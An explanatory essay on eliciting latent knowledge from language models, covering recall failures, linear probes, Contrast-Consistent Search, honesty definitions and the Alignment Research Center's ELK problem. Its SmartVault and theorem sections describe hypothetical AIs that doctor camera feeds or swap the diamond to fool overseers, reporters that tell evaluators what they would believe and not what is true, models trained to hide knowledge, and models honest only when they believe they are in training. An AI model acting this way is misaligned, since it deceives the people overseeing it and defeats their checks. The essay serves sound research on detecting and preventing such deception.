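# Extracting latent knowledge from language models, and whether models can report what they have learned

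## What a language model can know without saying it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model learns a great deal about the world by learning to predict text, but its answers don't always reflect what it has learned. It can get a question wrong, then answer correctly when the question is reworded. It can also deny a fact that clearly influences its other replies. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and can use but does not state, or that its questioner cannot check. Elicitation is any procedure meant to extract this information, either from inside the model or through its answers.

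Engineers care about this because fixing a model's failure to recall something it has learned is different from fixing a gap in what it has learned. Safety researchers also care because a model may come to hold information that its users cannot check, such as whether a long program contains a subtle fault, and the users then depend on getting that information out of the model.

### From text to activations

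In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain how a model processes the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers (60 in one model they studied). At each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network updates the list at each position. By the last layer, the list at "the" contains whatever the model will use from the whole phrase. The model converts this list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A good model gives a high probability to "Angels", Trout's baseball team. To write a longer text, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

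An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Activations exist only while the model processes a text, but the weights, the billions of numbers that fix how each layer transforms its input, remain afterwards. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies an old distinction between standing and active attitudes to neural networks. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, but only sometimes actively judges that it is. In a neural network, standing attitudes would be in the weights and active ones in the activations. Reading activations therefore reveals, at best, the attitudes that the current text has made active.

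### Learning that leaves no record

Knowledge enters the weights in two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The program repeats this over a large part of the internet. The second phase, fine-tuning, is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. For chatbots, this usually includes having people rate the model's answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer. One form of fine-tuning that takes less compute leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, which changes the model's behaviour when attached.

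Neither phase of training records what the model learns. Each update makes tiny changes to a huge number of weights, and nothing in it notes which fact the model has just picked up. Searching the training data won't always reveal the fact either, because a model can infer things the data never state. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 500 first-person questions about health, lifestyle and similar topics, with answers that suited a user of one particular gender. No sentence in the data stated the gender, but the model inferred it and applied it to new questions whose right answer depended on it.

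### Why the answer and the knowledge part company

The simplest cause is imitation. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the research group EleutherAI, points out that people often say false things, so the most likely text is not always true. Training on human ratings can teach a model to be agreeable, because raters may prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Developers can also deliberately train a model to conceal what it knows, as Cywiński and colleagues did with the model just described, which denies having any idea of the user's gender.

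Models often fail to recall a fact they have stored, even when nothing pushes them away from the right answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but cannot recall. They tested storage by giving the model the original passage, cut off just before the key name, and having it supply the name. They tested recall by asking about the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions. In their example, a model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

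GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer without reasoning first. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The reversed questions provide cleaner evidence, because models were worse at producing the answers to them but no worse at picking those answers from a list. Reasoning first also let models recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

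A much smaller hint can have a similar effect. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models only the first token of the right answer and let them finish it. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in English when the answer had at least two tokens, whereas a random first token made every model worse. Because the first token gives away part of the answer, Sok and colleagues also compared correct openings with wrong openings of the same type that the model had rated equally probable beforehand, and found that models continued the correct ones more confidently. The models seem to recognise a correct opening that they rarely produce unaided. Sok and colleagues compare this to a person having a word on the tip of the tongue, but do not claim that the mechanism is the same.

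Some of the information in a language model rarely shows up in its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of an answer, under a given method of scoring candidates, as the share of all right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The study compared scores from the model's own output probabilities with scores from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's activations. Across three small open models and about 1,700 questions, the probe revealed on average 40 percent more knowledge, in relative terms, than the output probabilities did, ranging from 14 percent for one model to 57 percent for another. For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

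A model may also hold information that it was never trained to put into words. Chalmers cites a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play Othello. The network output only moves, but probes could read from its activations which squares held black pieces and which held white ones, so the network was keeping track of a board it could not describe.

### Truthful and honest

Because a model's output can differ from what it knows, a correct answer is not necessarily a sincere one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines both ideas. An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if no alternative is more likely according to the model's own picture of the world, given what the model observes. Writing P for the probabilities in that picture, the answer y is honest when P(y | what the model observes) is at least as high as the probability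 of any alternative.

Their example is a football referee whose linesmen are right 99 percent of the time. If they wrongly flag a player offside and the referee trusts them and rules accordingly, the ruling is honest because the referee believes it, but untruthful because the player was onside. If the referee trusted the flag but waved play on to please the crowd, the ruling would be dishonest, though it would happen to be truthful.

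Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) say in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests that claim to measure honesty measure truthfulness instead. Their own test separates the two. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the tester first elicits what the model believes and then pressures it to say something else, across more than 1,500 examples. Ren and colleagues found that larger models held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them. The method depends heavily on its first step because it treats the model's unpressured answer as its belief. The failures of recall described above show how far such an answer can fall short of what a model has stored.

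A mismatch between a model's answer and its activations does not prove that the model is lying. Some researchers concluded that models were lying because probes were more accurate than the models' answers. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, questioned that conclusion and looked for other explanations for the mismatch. Imitation and poor recall are obvious possibilities.

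### What "knows" means, and whether models believe anything

A model can be said to "know" something, in a modest sense that experiments can test, if it contains the information and uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann show why containing the information isn't enough with the example of an uncle who gives investment advice. A shrewd listener might extract good forecasts from what the uncle says, but the uncle buys stocks based on his own, worse forecasts, so it would be odd to call the good ones his beliefs. Similarly, a probe can extract information that the model doesn't use. Gekhman and colleagues show that the information is present, but not how much the model uses it. The Othello experiment also provides evidence of use. When the researchers altered the activations so that a black piece on one square read as white, the network made moves that suited a white piece.

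Researchers disagree about whether such states amount to beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan holds that a bare language model only models which words tend to follow which, so that saying it knows something is a figure of speech, like saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called such systems stochastic parrots. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that both arguments wrongly infer how a system works from what it is for. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, tracking what is true could be a good way to predict text. Their reply rebuts the claim that models cannot have beliefs, but it does not show that models have any, and they call the question largely empirical.

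*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a further difficulty. A model's activations could represent the world without being beliefs, because a belief is defective when it is false, whereas a state that tracks what people would write next is not defective when those people are mistaken.

In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn the dispute into four requirements, each of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

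- **Accuracy:** what a probe decodes is mostly true on subjects where the model ought to be right.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs fit together, so that a high score for "Paris is in France" goes with a low one for "Paris is not in France".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works for cities, numbers and everything else.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state in producing its output, so that editing the state changes what it writes.

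None of these is sufficient on its own. Early probes scored above 80 percent on common facts but only 40 to 60 percent once the test included negated sentences, so they were detecting something that merely coincided with truth. Coherence is weak by itself because "most people believe this" can behave as consistently as "this is true". Herrmann and Levinstein cite mildly discouraging evidence on uniformity. The direction that separates activations for true statements from those for false ones appears to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

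Chalmers suggests asking which "generalized" attitudes a model has, without first settling whether it has a mind. Even a thermostat has attitudes in this undemanding sense, since it represents the temperature and has a target, though few people would say that it thinks. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a similarly moderate position, on the ground that the main arguments for denying models any mentality beg the question.

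Another approach ignores the model's internals and tests whether attributing beliefs to it helps predict its behavior. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 prompts about each of hundreds of cases, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. They then tried to explain all 16 responses to a case with a single degree of belief, requiring that a higher degree of belief make the corresponding action more likely. For the most capable models, degrees of belief inferred from one kind of response correctly ranked the other kind in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. Weak models did much worse.

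This is good evidence that strong models behave as if they held beliefs, at least in one-off decisions with two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all of it and still decline to call these states beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and Smolin and Wilder's data support this. When they let two models reason before answering, about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a single case came from which line of reasoning it happened to write.

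A user who wants to know whether a program is faulty doesn't need to settle most of these philosophical questions. They matter more for honesty, because its definition refers to what the model considers most likely. If the model has no reasonably stable view on a matter, it has nothing to report honestly.

### Two routes to the same information

White-box methods, such as probing and steering, use a model's activations or weights. In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the activations and observes how the model's behaviour changes. In the best-known case, which Chalmers recounts, researchers amplified a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to talk about the bridge obsessively. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, such as asking the model plain questions or writing the first words of its reply and letting it continue.

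Both routes have weaknesses. A standard probe finds only what its maker thought to look for, and needs examples with known answers to learn from. A self-report, meaning whatever a model says about its own knowledge or state, is just more text from the same model. Levinstein and Herrmann expect that a model questioned about its beliefs will produce a reasonable-sounding reply in line with its training, without consulting any inner record. Neither route can yet settle what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Those that relied on activations or output probabilities lost much of the accuracy they had shown on models that were only told to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning stayed more accurate, partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to confirm the beliefs. Neither route yet puts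 a half-formed idea into words, learns from questions where it fails, and revises it, as a student does when explaining an idea to a teacher.

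## Why rewarding correct answers does not guarantee honest ones

When a model knows things that its users cannot check, developers can reward it for correct answers to questions they can check and hope that it stays truthful when the questions get harder. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the best-known argument for doubting that it will in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does mainly theoretical research on AI safety. The report gave the problem its name, which researchers often shorten to ELK.

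### The vault

The report's example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with more sensors and moving parts than a person could operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes the current camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many sequences, scores the predicted videos with a model of human judgement, and carries out a sequence whose video scores well.

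Some videos look good only because the AI's actions make them misleading. The AI might swap the diamond for a fake or doctor the camera feed, and the people watching would see a diamond on its pedestal and approve. To predict that the camera would still show a diamond after the real one was gone, the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu do not want the diamond's safety to depend on an arms race with the vault's AI. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

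For this, the developers imagine adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. Training the reporter requires examples with known answers, so they let a weak AI whose tricks are all obvious on camera run the vault, and have people label what happened.

### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, they would reply as follows:

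| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes, it is there | Yes, it is there |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No, it is gone | No, it is gone |
| A thief takes it behind a perfectly doctored feed | No | No, it is gone | Yes, it is there |

The two reporters give identical answers throughout training, so they get identical scores and training does not favor either one. If the people labelling the videos make a mistake, the simulator even scores higher, because it reproduces the mistake. Asking the reporter whether it is honest does not help. In a mock dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a simulator says that it is completely honest because that is what its questioner is most likely to believe.

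To make the contrast precise, Christiano, Cotra and Xu suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the person's has a single variable for where the diamond is. The translator sets the person's variable by finding the diamond's coordinates in the predictor's net and checking whether they lie inside the vault. The simulator copies only the actions and the video into the person's net and infers everything else as the person would.

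The three acknowledge that real networks are messier than this, but they see no reason why a sound method should fail in such a tidy case. They test proposals through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where it would fail. One coherent failure is enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely the situation, so a rejected method might still work well in practice.

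### Fixes and counterexamples

One proposed fix is to get better labels by having a human operator tamper with the vault on purpose and then label the video using inside knowledge. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks for three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would be penalized for contradicting the operator's label. But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough observer who checks for all hundred flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss the tampering when the AI exploited some fact about transistors that no human knows.

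The developers could respond by using AI assistants to extend human knowledge. The breaker replies that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science that people can follow. Christiano, Cotra and Xu compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could take far more resources to train. A bad reporter would then simulate the best-informed human that the developers' resources allowed.

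People might instead try to adopt the machine's own model of the world. That model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and then a person using it could predict the video perfectly and still not know whether the diamond was there. This problem, in which human and machine concepts do not correspond, is called ontology mismatch. A simple case would be people who think in terms of solid objects questioning an AI that represents only atoms. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry more about mismatches too messy to describe this simply.

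Another kind of fix adds a penalty to training to favour the translator over the human simulator. A penalty on complexity might do this, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But that mapping may have to grow as the predictor becomes larger and its concepts move further from human ones, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If it does, the simulator would at some point become the simpler of the two. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, though Christiano, Cotra and Xu found that objection less decisive and left the idea open.

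In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 to 56 of them, but it had a counterexample for each of the main types of proposal. Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers differ between two situations with identical videos, since a simulator cannot tell them apart. However, a bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state to choose randomly among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video, so its answers would differ without being any more honest.

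### The problem as a diagram

These arguments depend on judgements about which situations are plausible. Friedl and colleagues formalise part of the problem with definitions and proofs, using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles represent features of the world, squares represent decisions and diamonds represent rewards. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision means the decision-maker knows the value of whatever the arrow comes from.

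The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather using a report of three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed). In a diagram of the example, the measurements and the question are circles with arrows into a square, which represents the AI's answer. Sunshine is another circle. It has arrows to the measurements because it affects them, but none to the answer because no instrument records it. The problem is hard because there is also no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The developers have only the same measurements as the AI, so they cannot make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

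An AI may know more than its developers because it observes more or because it makes better use of the same information. For example, a drone and its operator might receive the same laser scans, but only the drone can work out the shapes of objects from them.

The diagram also represents changes in circumstances, such as the wind gauge jamming so that it reads zero regardless of the wind. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives a way of answering for every such change, and call it robustly capable if its answers earn the highest expected reward in every case. If the developers check the AI's answers against a second weather station, a robustly capable agent that learns the gauge has jammed will stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

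Defining honesty requires a second diagram, which represents the world as the agent believes it to be. An answer is honest if the agent considers no alternative more likely to be true. An agent that assigns a 60 percent probability to sunshine and 20 percent each to rain and fog is honest if it says that the sun was shining, even if it doesn't mention the 60 percent. Developers usually cannot see this second diagram, so they cannot reward honesty directly and can reward only answers that they judge to be true.

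### When true and honest answers coincide

Theorem 4.1 gives some grounds for hope. It applies when the agent's observations settle the answer, meaning that anyone with those observations and a perfect model of the world would be certain of it. In almost all environments of a suitable kind, there is then a level of capability above which the agent's best guess is always right, so answering honestly and answering truthfully are the same for that agent.

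The proof uses an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, two of the same researchers. They showed that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned how causes and effects are connected in its environment. If the agent's expected reward is within δ of the best possible policy's, its probabilities differ from the true ones by at most Cδ, where C is a constant for that environment. A perfect model assigns the true answer a probability of 1, so the agent assigns it at least 1 − Cδ. Once Cδ is below one half, the true answer is more probable than any alternative, and an honest agent will give it.

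The condition on the observations is demanding. Friedl and colleagues require only that the most probable answer be almost always right, but they prove that this amounts to requiring certainty. Temperature, rainfall and wind speed rarely settle whether the sun was shining, so the theorem does not normally apply to their own sunshine question. Rewarding truth can still encourage honesty when the agent is unsure, because an agent rewarded for every true answer maximises its expected reward by giving the answer it thinks most probable, but this requires an infallible checker, which is difficult to find.

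### When the checker can be wrong

Under Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest if the checker makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's observations make one answer most likely to be true and a different answer most likely to win the checker's approval. For example, raters might always approve programs with tidy comments, even faulty ones. The agent is rewarded for matching the raters' verdict, so its best policy is to predict that verdict. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If raters mislabelled one program in ten with no pattern, the true answer would still be the best prediction of their label.

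The theorem describes agents that earn the highest possible reward, but real training usually stops short of that. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) points to experiments in which Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models avoided some of the weaker models' errors, but not all.

Theorem 5.2 concerns training with no labeling mistakes. Suppose an engineer labels every training program correctly, but would miss subtle faults in some programs outside the training data. An agent might learn to say whether a program is correct, or to say what the engineer would conclude. Both policies give the same answers on every training program, so both earn full reward. If the training method favors neither, it may produce either one. An agent that learns the second policy will tell the engineer that a faulty program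 is correct whenever the engineer would miss the fault.

This generalises the vault argument. Friedl and colleagues call the dishonest agent an evaluation simulator because the checker need not be human. They derive the theorem from a broader result about goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that just happened to match the intended one during training.

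### How far the impossibility reaches

Theorem 5.2, described as an impossibility theorem, rules out only a guarantee of honest answers. It shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely that is. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which is that training could produce any agent with a perfect score. Under that assumption, training could produce a bad agent if one with a perfect score exists. The proof shows that one exists whenever the checker is reliable in training but fallible somewhere else.

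Friedl and colleagues claim in their abstract that no feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This is somewhat broader than what their theorem establishes, because a method could reward behaviour alone and still favour honest models through the way the training algorithm searches. But they count a method as indifferent if, for all the developers know, it might produce either agent. A method with a bias towards honesty therefore falls outside the theorem only if the developers have good reason to believe the bias exists.

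The proofs also assume that the human and the AI divide the world into the same variables. This makes the negative result more striking, since honesty is not guaranteed even when both sides mean the same thing by "diamond", but it seriously restricts the hopeful result. If an agent has no variable that corresponds to a question, it has no most probable answer to that question, and the definition of honesty does not apply. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work. Christiano, Cotra and Xu saw the mismatch between human and AI variables as a crucial part of the problem, so the formal version omits much of what made the original hard.

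Feedback from inside the model is another way around the theorem. A translator and a simulator behave alike in training but calculate their answers differently, so developers who could read those calculations might reward one and not the other. The 2021 report had already concluded that information beyond behaviour seemed necessary, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. Probes could be one source of this feedback, and other researchers train models to report on themselves. The prize contest exposed a risk in this approach: penalising a reporter whose internals look like a simulation of a human may produce a simulator whose workings are too scrambled to recognise.

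Networks' bias toward learning simpler functions first might also help. Harris and colleagues suggest that if a model has a clear concept of the right answer, giving that answer may be simpler than copying a rater's quirks. This would explain why the strong models in Burns's experiments corrected some of their teachers' errors. But some rules that lead to errors are simple too, such as "agree with the user", which earns a lot of reward from raters who like agreement. If Christiano, Cotra and Xu are right about complexity, the bias could also favor dishonest answers as models develop concepts that humans lack. None of this evidence shows whether the bias favors honest answers on questions that people cannot check.

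### Telling the model who is judging

Harris and colleagues propose evaluation-conditioned training, in which each training example comes with a description of the evaluator who judged it, including that evaluator's weaknesses. At deployment, the developers describe an ideal evaluator instead. They hope the model will have learned how its answers should depend on the evaluator, and will extend that pattern to an evaluator better than any described in training.

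Harris and colleagues tested this on two small models. In the first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on progressive and conservative political writing, with each piece labelled by its slant. They then gave the model the label "unbiased", which it had never seen in training. An AI judge rated 64.8 percent of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after training without labels and 49.4 percent after training with shuffled labels. The model had scored 82 percent before any of this training, so the method recovered less than half of the loss. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training texts, and the researchers treat the result only as evidence of the direction of the effect.

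The second experiment is closer to the vault example. Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and a label described how suggestible the evaluator was. The model earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for wrongly accepting one, depending on the label. At test time, the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. The model then accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent after training without labels. Its overall accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 percent. These figures are averages over nine training runs; the method worked in six and failed in three.

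The models in this experiment did not have to extrapolate very far. Rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it across half of the training range, so the strict evaluator at test time continued a pattern they had seen. Both experiments also involved only things that people could check. On harder questions, the ambiguity behind Theorem 5.2 could return in a new form. A model might learn to answer as an ideal evaluator would, or as people imagine one would, and both approaches would give the same answers on every example that people had judged correctly.

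### The Center's programme in 2026

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of the proposals in the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report as alternatives that the center no longer pursues. The center turned to studying why a network produces a given output. It planned to use the answer for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging cases where a good-looking output arises in an unusual way. In the vault example, the method would flag a prediction in which the camera showed a diamond for some reason other than the diamond being there, which is the usual reason.

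That plan has stalled. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". The Center now concentrates on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. Such estimates could reveal a catastrophic behaviour too rare to appear in any test. For one simple type of network with random weights, the Center's method already outperforms sampling. Trained networks are harder because training gives their weights structure that the method would have to account for. The researcher says the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of that kind.

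Christiano returned in 2026 to lead the Center and has also joined OpenAI's board (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a plan to find explanations of why a model does well in training, use them to predict what it will do elsewhere, and train against those predictions. Such an explanation might show, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan assumes that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it, and Christiano gives this less than even odds.

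In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at about 50 percent. His newer estimate, for a different and broader target, gives the Center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

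## Probes: reading the right answer from a model that gives the wrong one

Researchers have tried to read what a model knows from its activations instead of from what it writes, so that they can tell an honest model from one that simulates its human evaluator. The simplest tool for reading activations this way is the linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for truth, a researcher starts with statements known to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). The researcher runs the model on each statement and saves the activation at one layer, usually from the end of the statement, since no earlier position reflects the whole sentence.

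The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total t into a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−t). Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only two, 0.8 and 0.3, and the probe had weights of 3 and −2 and a constant of −0.5. The total would be 2.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.3, which the formula converts to 0.79. The researcher would read this as a 79 percent probability that the statement is true.

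Training adjusts the probe's weights until its outputs are close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. This is logistic regression, and it leaves the language model unchanged. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it each activation lies. A cruder method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the result as the direction. Researchers like these simple probes because a complex one might compute the answer itself, whereas a linear probe can succeed only if the model's activations already separate true statements from false ones along a single direction.

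The usual test is whether a probe works on topics it was not trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained small neural networks as probes on several topics and tested them on another. With activations from LLaMA 30b, accuracy on the unseen topic ranged from 69 to 97 percent.

But a probe can learn any feature that separates its labelled examples. People can label only statements they are sure about, so a probe trained on their labels may pick out statements that are "true and easy to verify" or "true and commonly believed" instead of all true statements. This matters most when a model has learned things that the people questioning it don't know.

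Probes can fail on negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on negated scientific facts, accuracy was 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53 to 60 percent.

The choice of layer may explain part of the trouble. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were almost perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but at layers 4 to 10 they misclassified almost all negated facts. Probes from the middle layers worked on both. This only partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann, who used activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, but it shows that a probe's failure at one layer is weak evidence about the rest of the model.

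### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that tries to identify truth without using labels. If "yes" is the right answer to a clear question, "no" is the wrong one, and CCS searches for a direction in the model's activations that respects this rule.

CCS first turns every question into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", the pair consists of x+, the question followed by "Yes", and x−, the question followed by "No". The two activations differ partly because the texts end in different words, which is of no interest. To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, and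 training adjusts the probe to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term penalises inconsistency. Suppose p(x+) is 0.9 and p(x−) is 0.2. The second probability implies that "Yes" is right with probability 0.8, so the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The second term is the square of the smaller probability, 0.04, which brings the loss to 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would be consistent but useless, and the second term raises its loss to 0.25. The first term is also necessary, because a probe could make the second term zero by giving every text a probability of 0.

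CCS answers the question by averaging p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). Here the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes. However, the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways round and kept the better result, so a CCS probe could never score below 50 percent.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for logistic regression with labels. The 67.2 percent figure includes a correction for the models' tendency to favour one answer over the other. Without it, their accuracy was 62.8 percent, so adjusting the threshold between "yes" and "no" closed about half of the gap to CCS without using activations.

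Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS probes on the same model were 82.1 percent accurate without the wrong answers in the prompt and 83.8 percent accurate with them. This was early evidence that a probe could recover the right answer even when the model's output was wrong.

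### Consistency without truth

The CCS loss does not refer to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p(x+) = 1 and p(x−) = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero. The theorem does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. In practice, the probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

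Unsupervised probes can easily detect a feature other than the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 percent, and many CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's.

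In a third experiment, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion but began with examples in which she misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted that Alice would misclassify the next company text. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

Burns had argued that a model probably contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth. They concede that their probes may have detected something simpler than Alice's opinion, such as whether the word "positive"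 or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt.

Levinstein and Herrmann reached a similar conclusion using plain facts and their negations. Their CCS probes on LLaMA 30b had a low loss but only 50 to 57 percent accuracy. At the last layer, the probes gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they were detecting the word "not" despite the step meant to remove such differences. Adding more rules of probability would exclude some false candidates but not all. For example, "true and commonly believed" would remain, because its probability and that of its opposite, "false or not commonly believed", add up to 1.

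Consistency was also probably not responsible for the original success. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and takes no account of logic. Most of the success probably came from the contrast pairs.

### Alice and Bob

To test whether a probe can find the right answer when a model gives a wrong one, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers on cue but could give right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets. Five datasets covered arithmetic, three covered cities, and the others covered science questions, book authors, product reviews and whether one sentence implies another.

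Each quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For example, the model accepts 25 + 13 = 38 for Alice, but for Bob it rejects 38 and accepts 48. In another dataset, Bob takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital.

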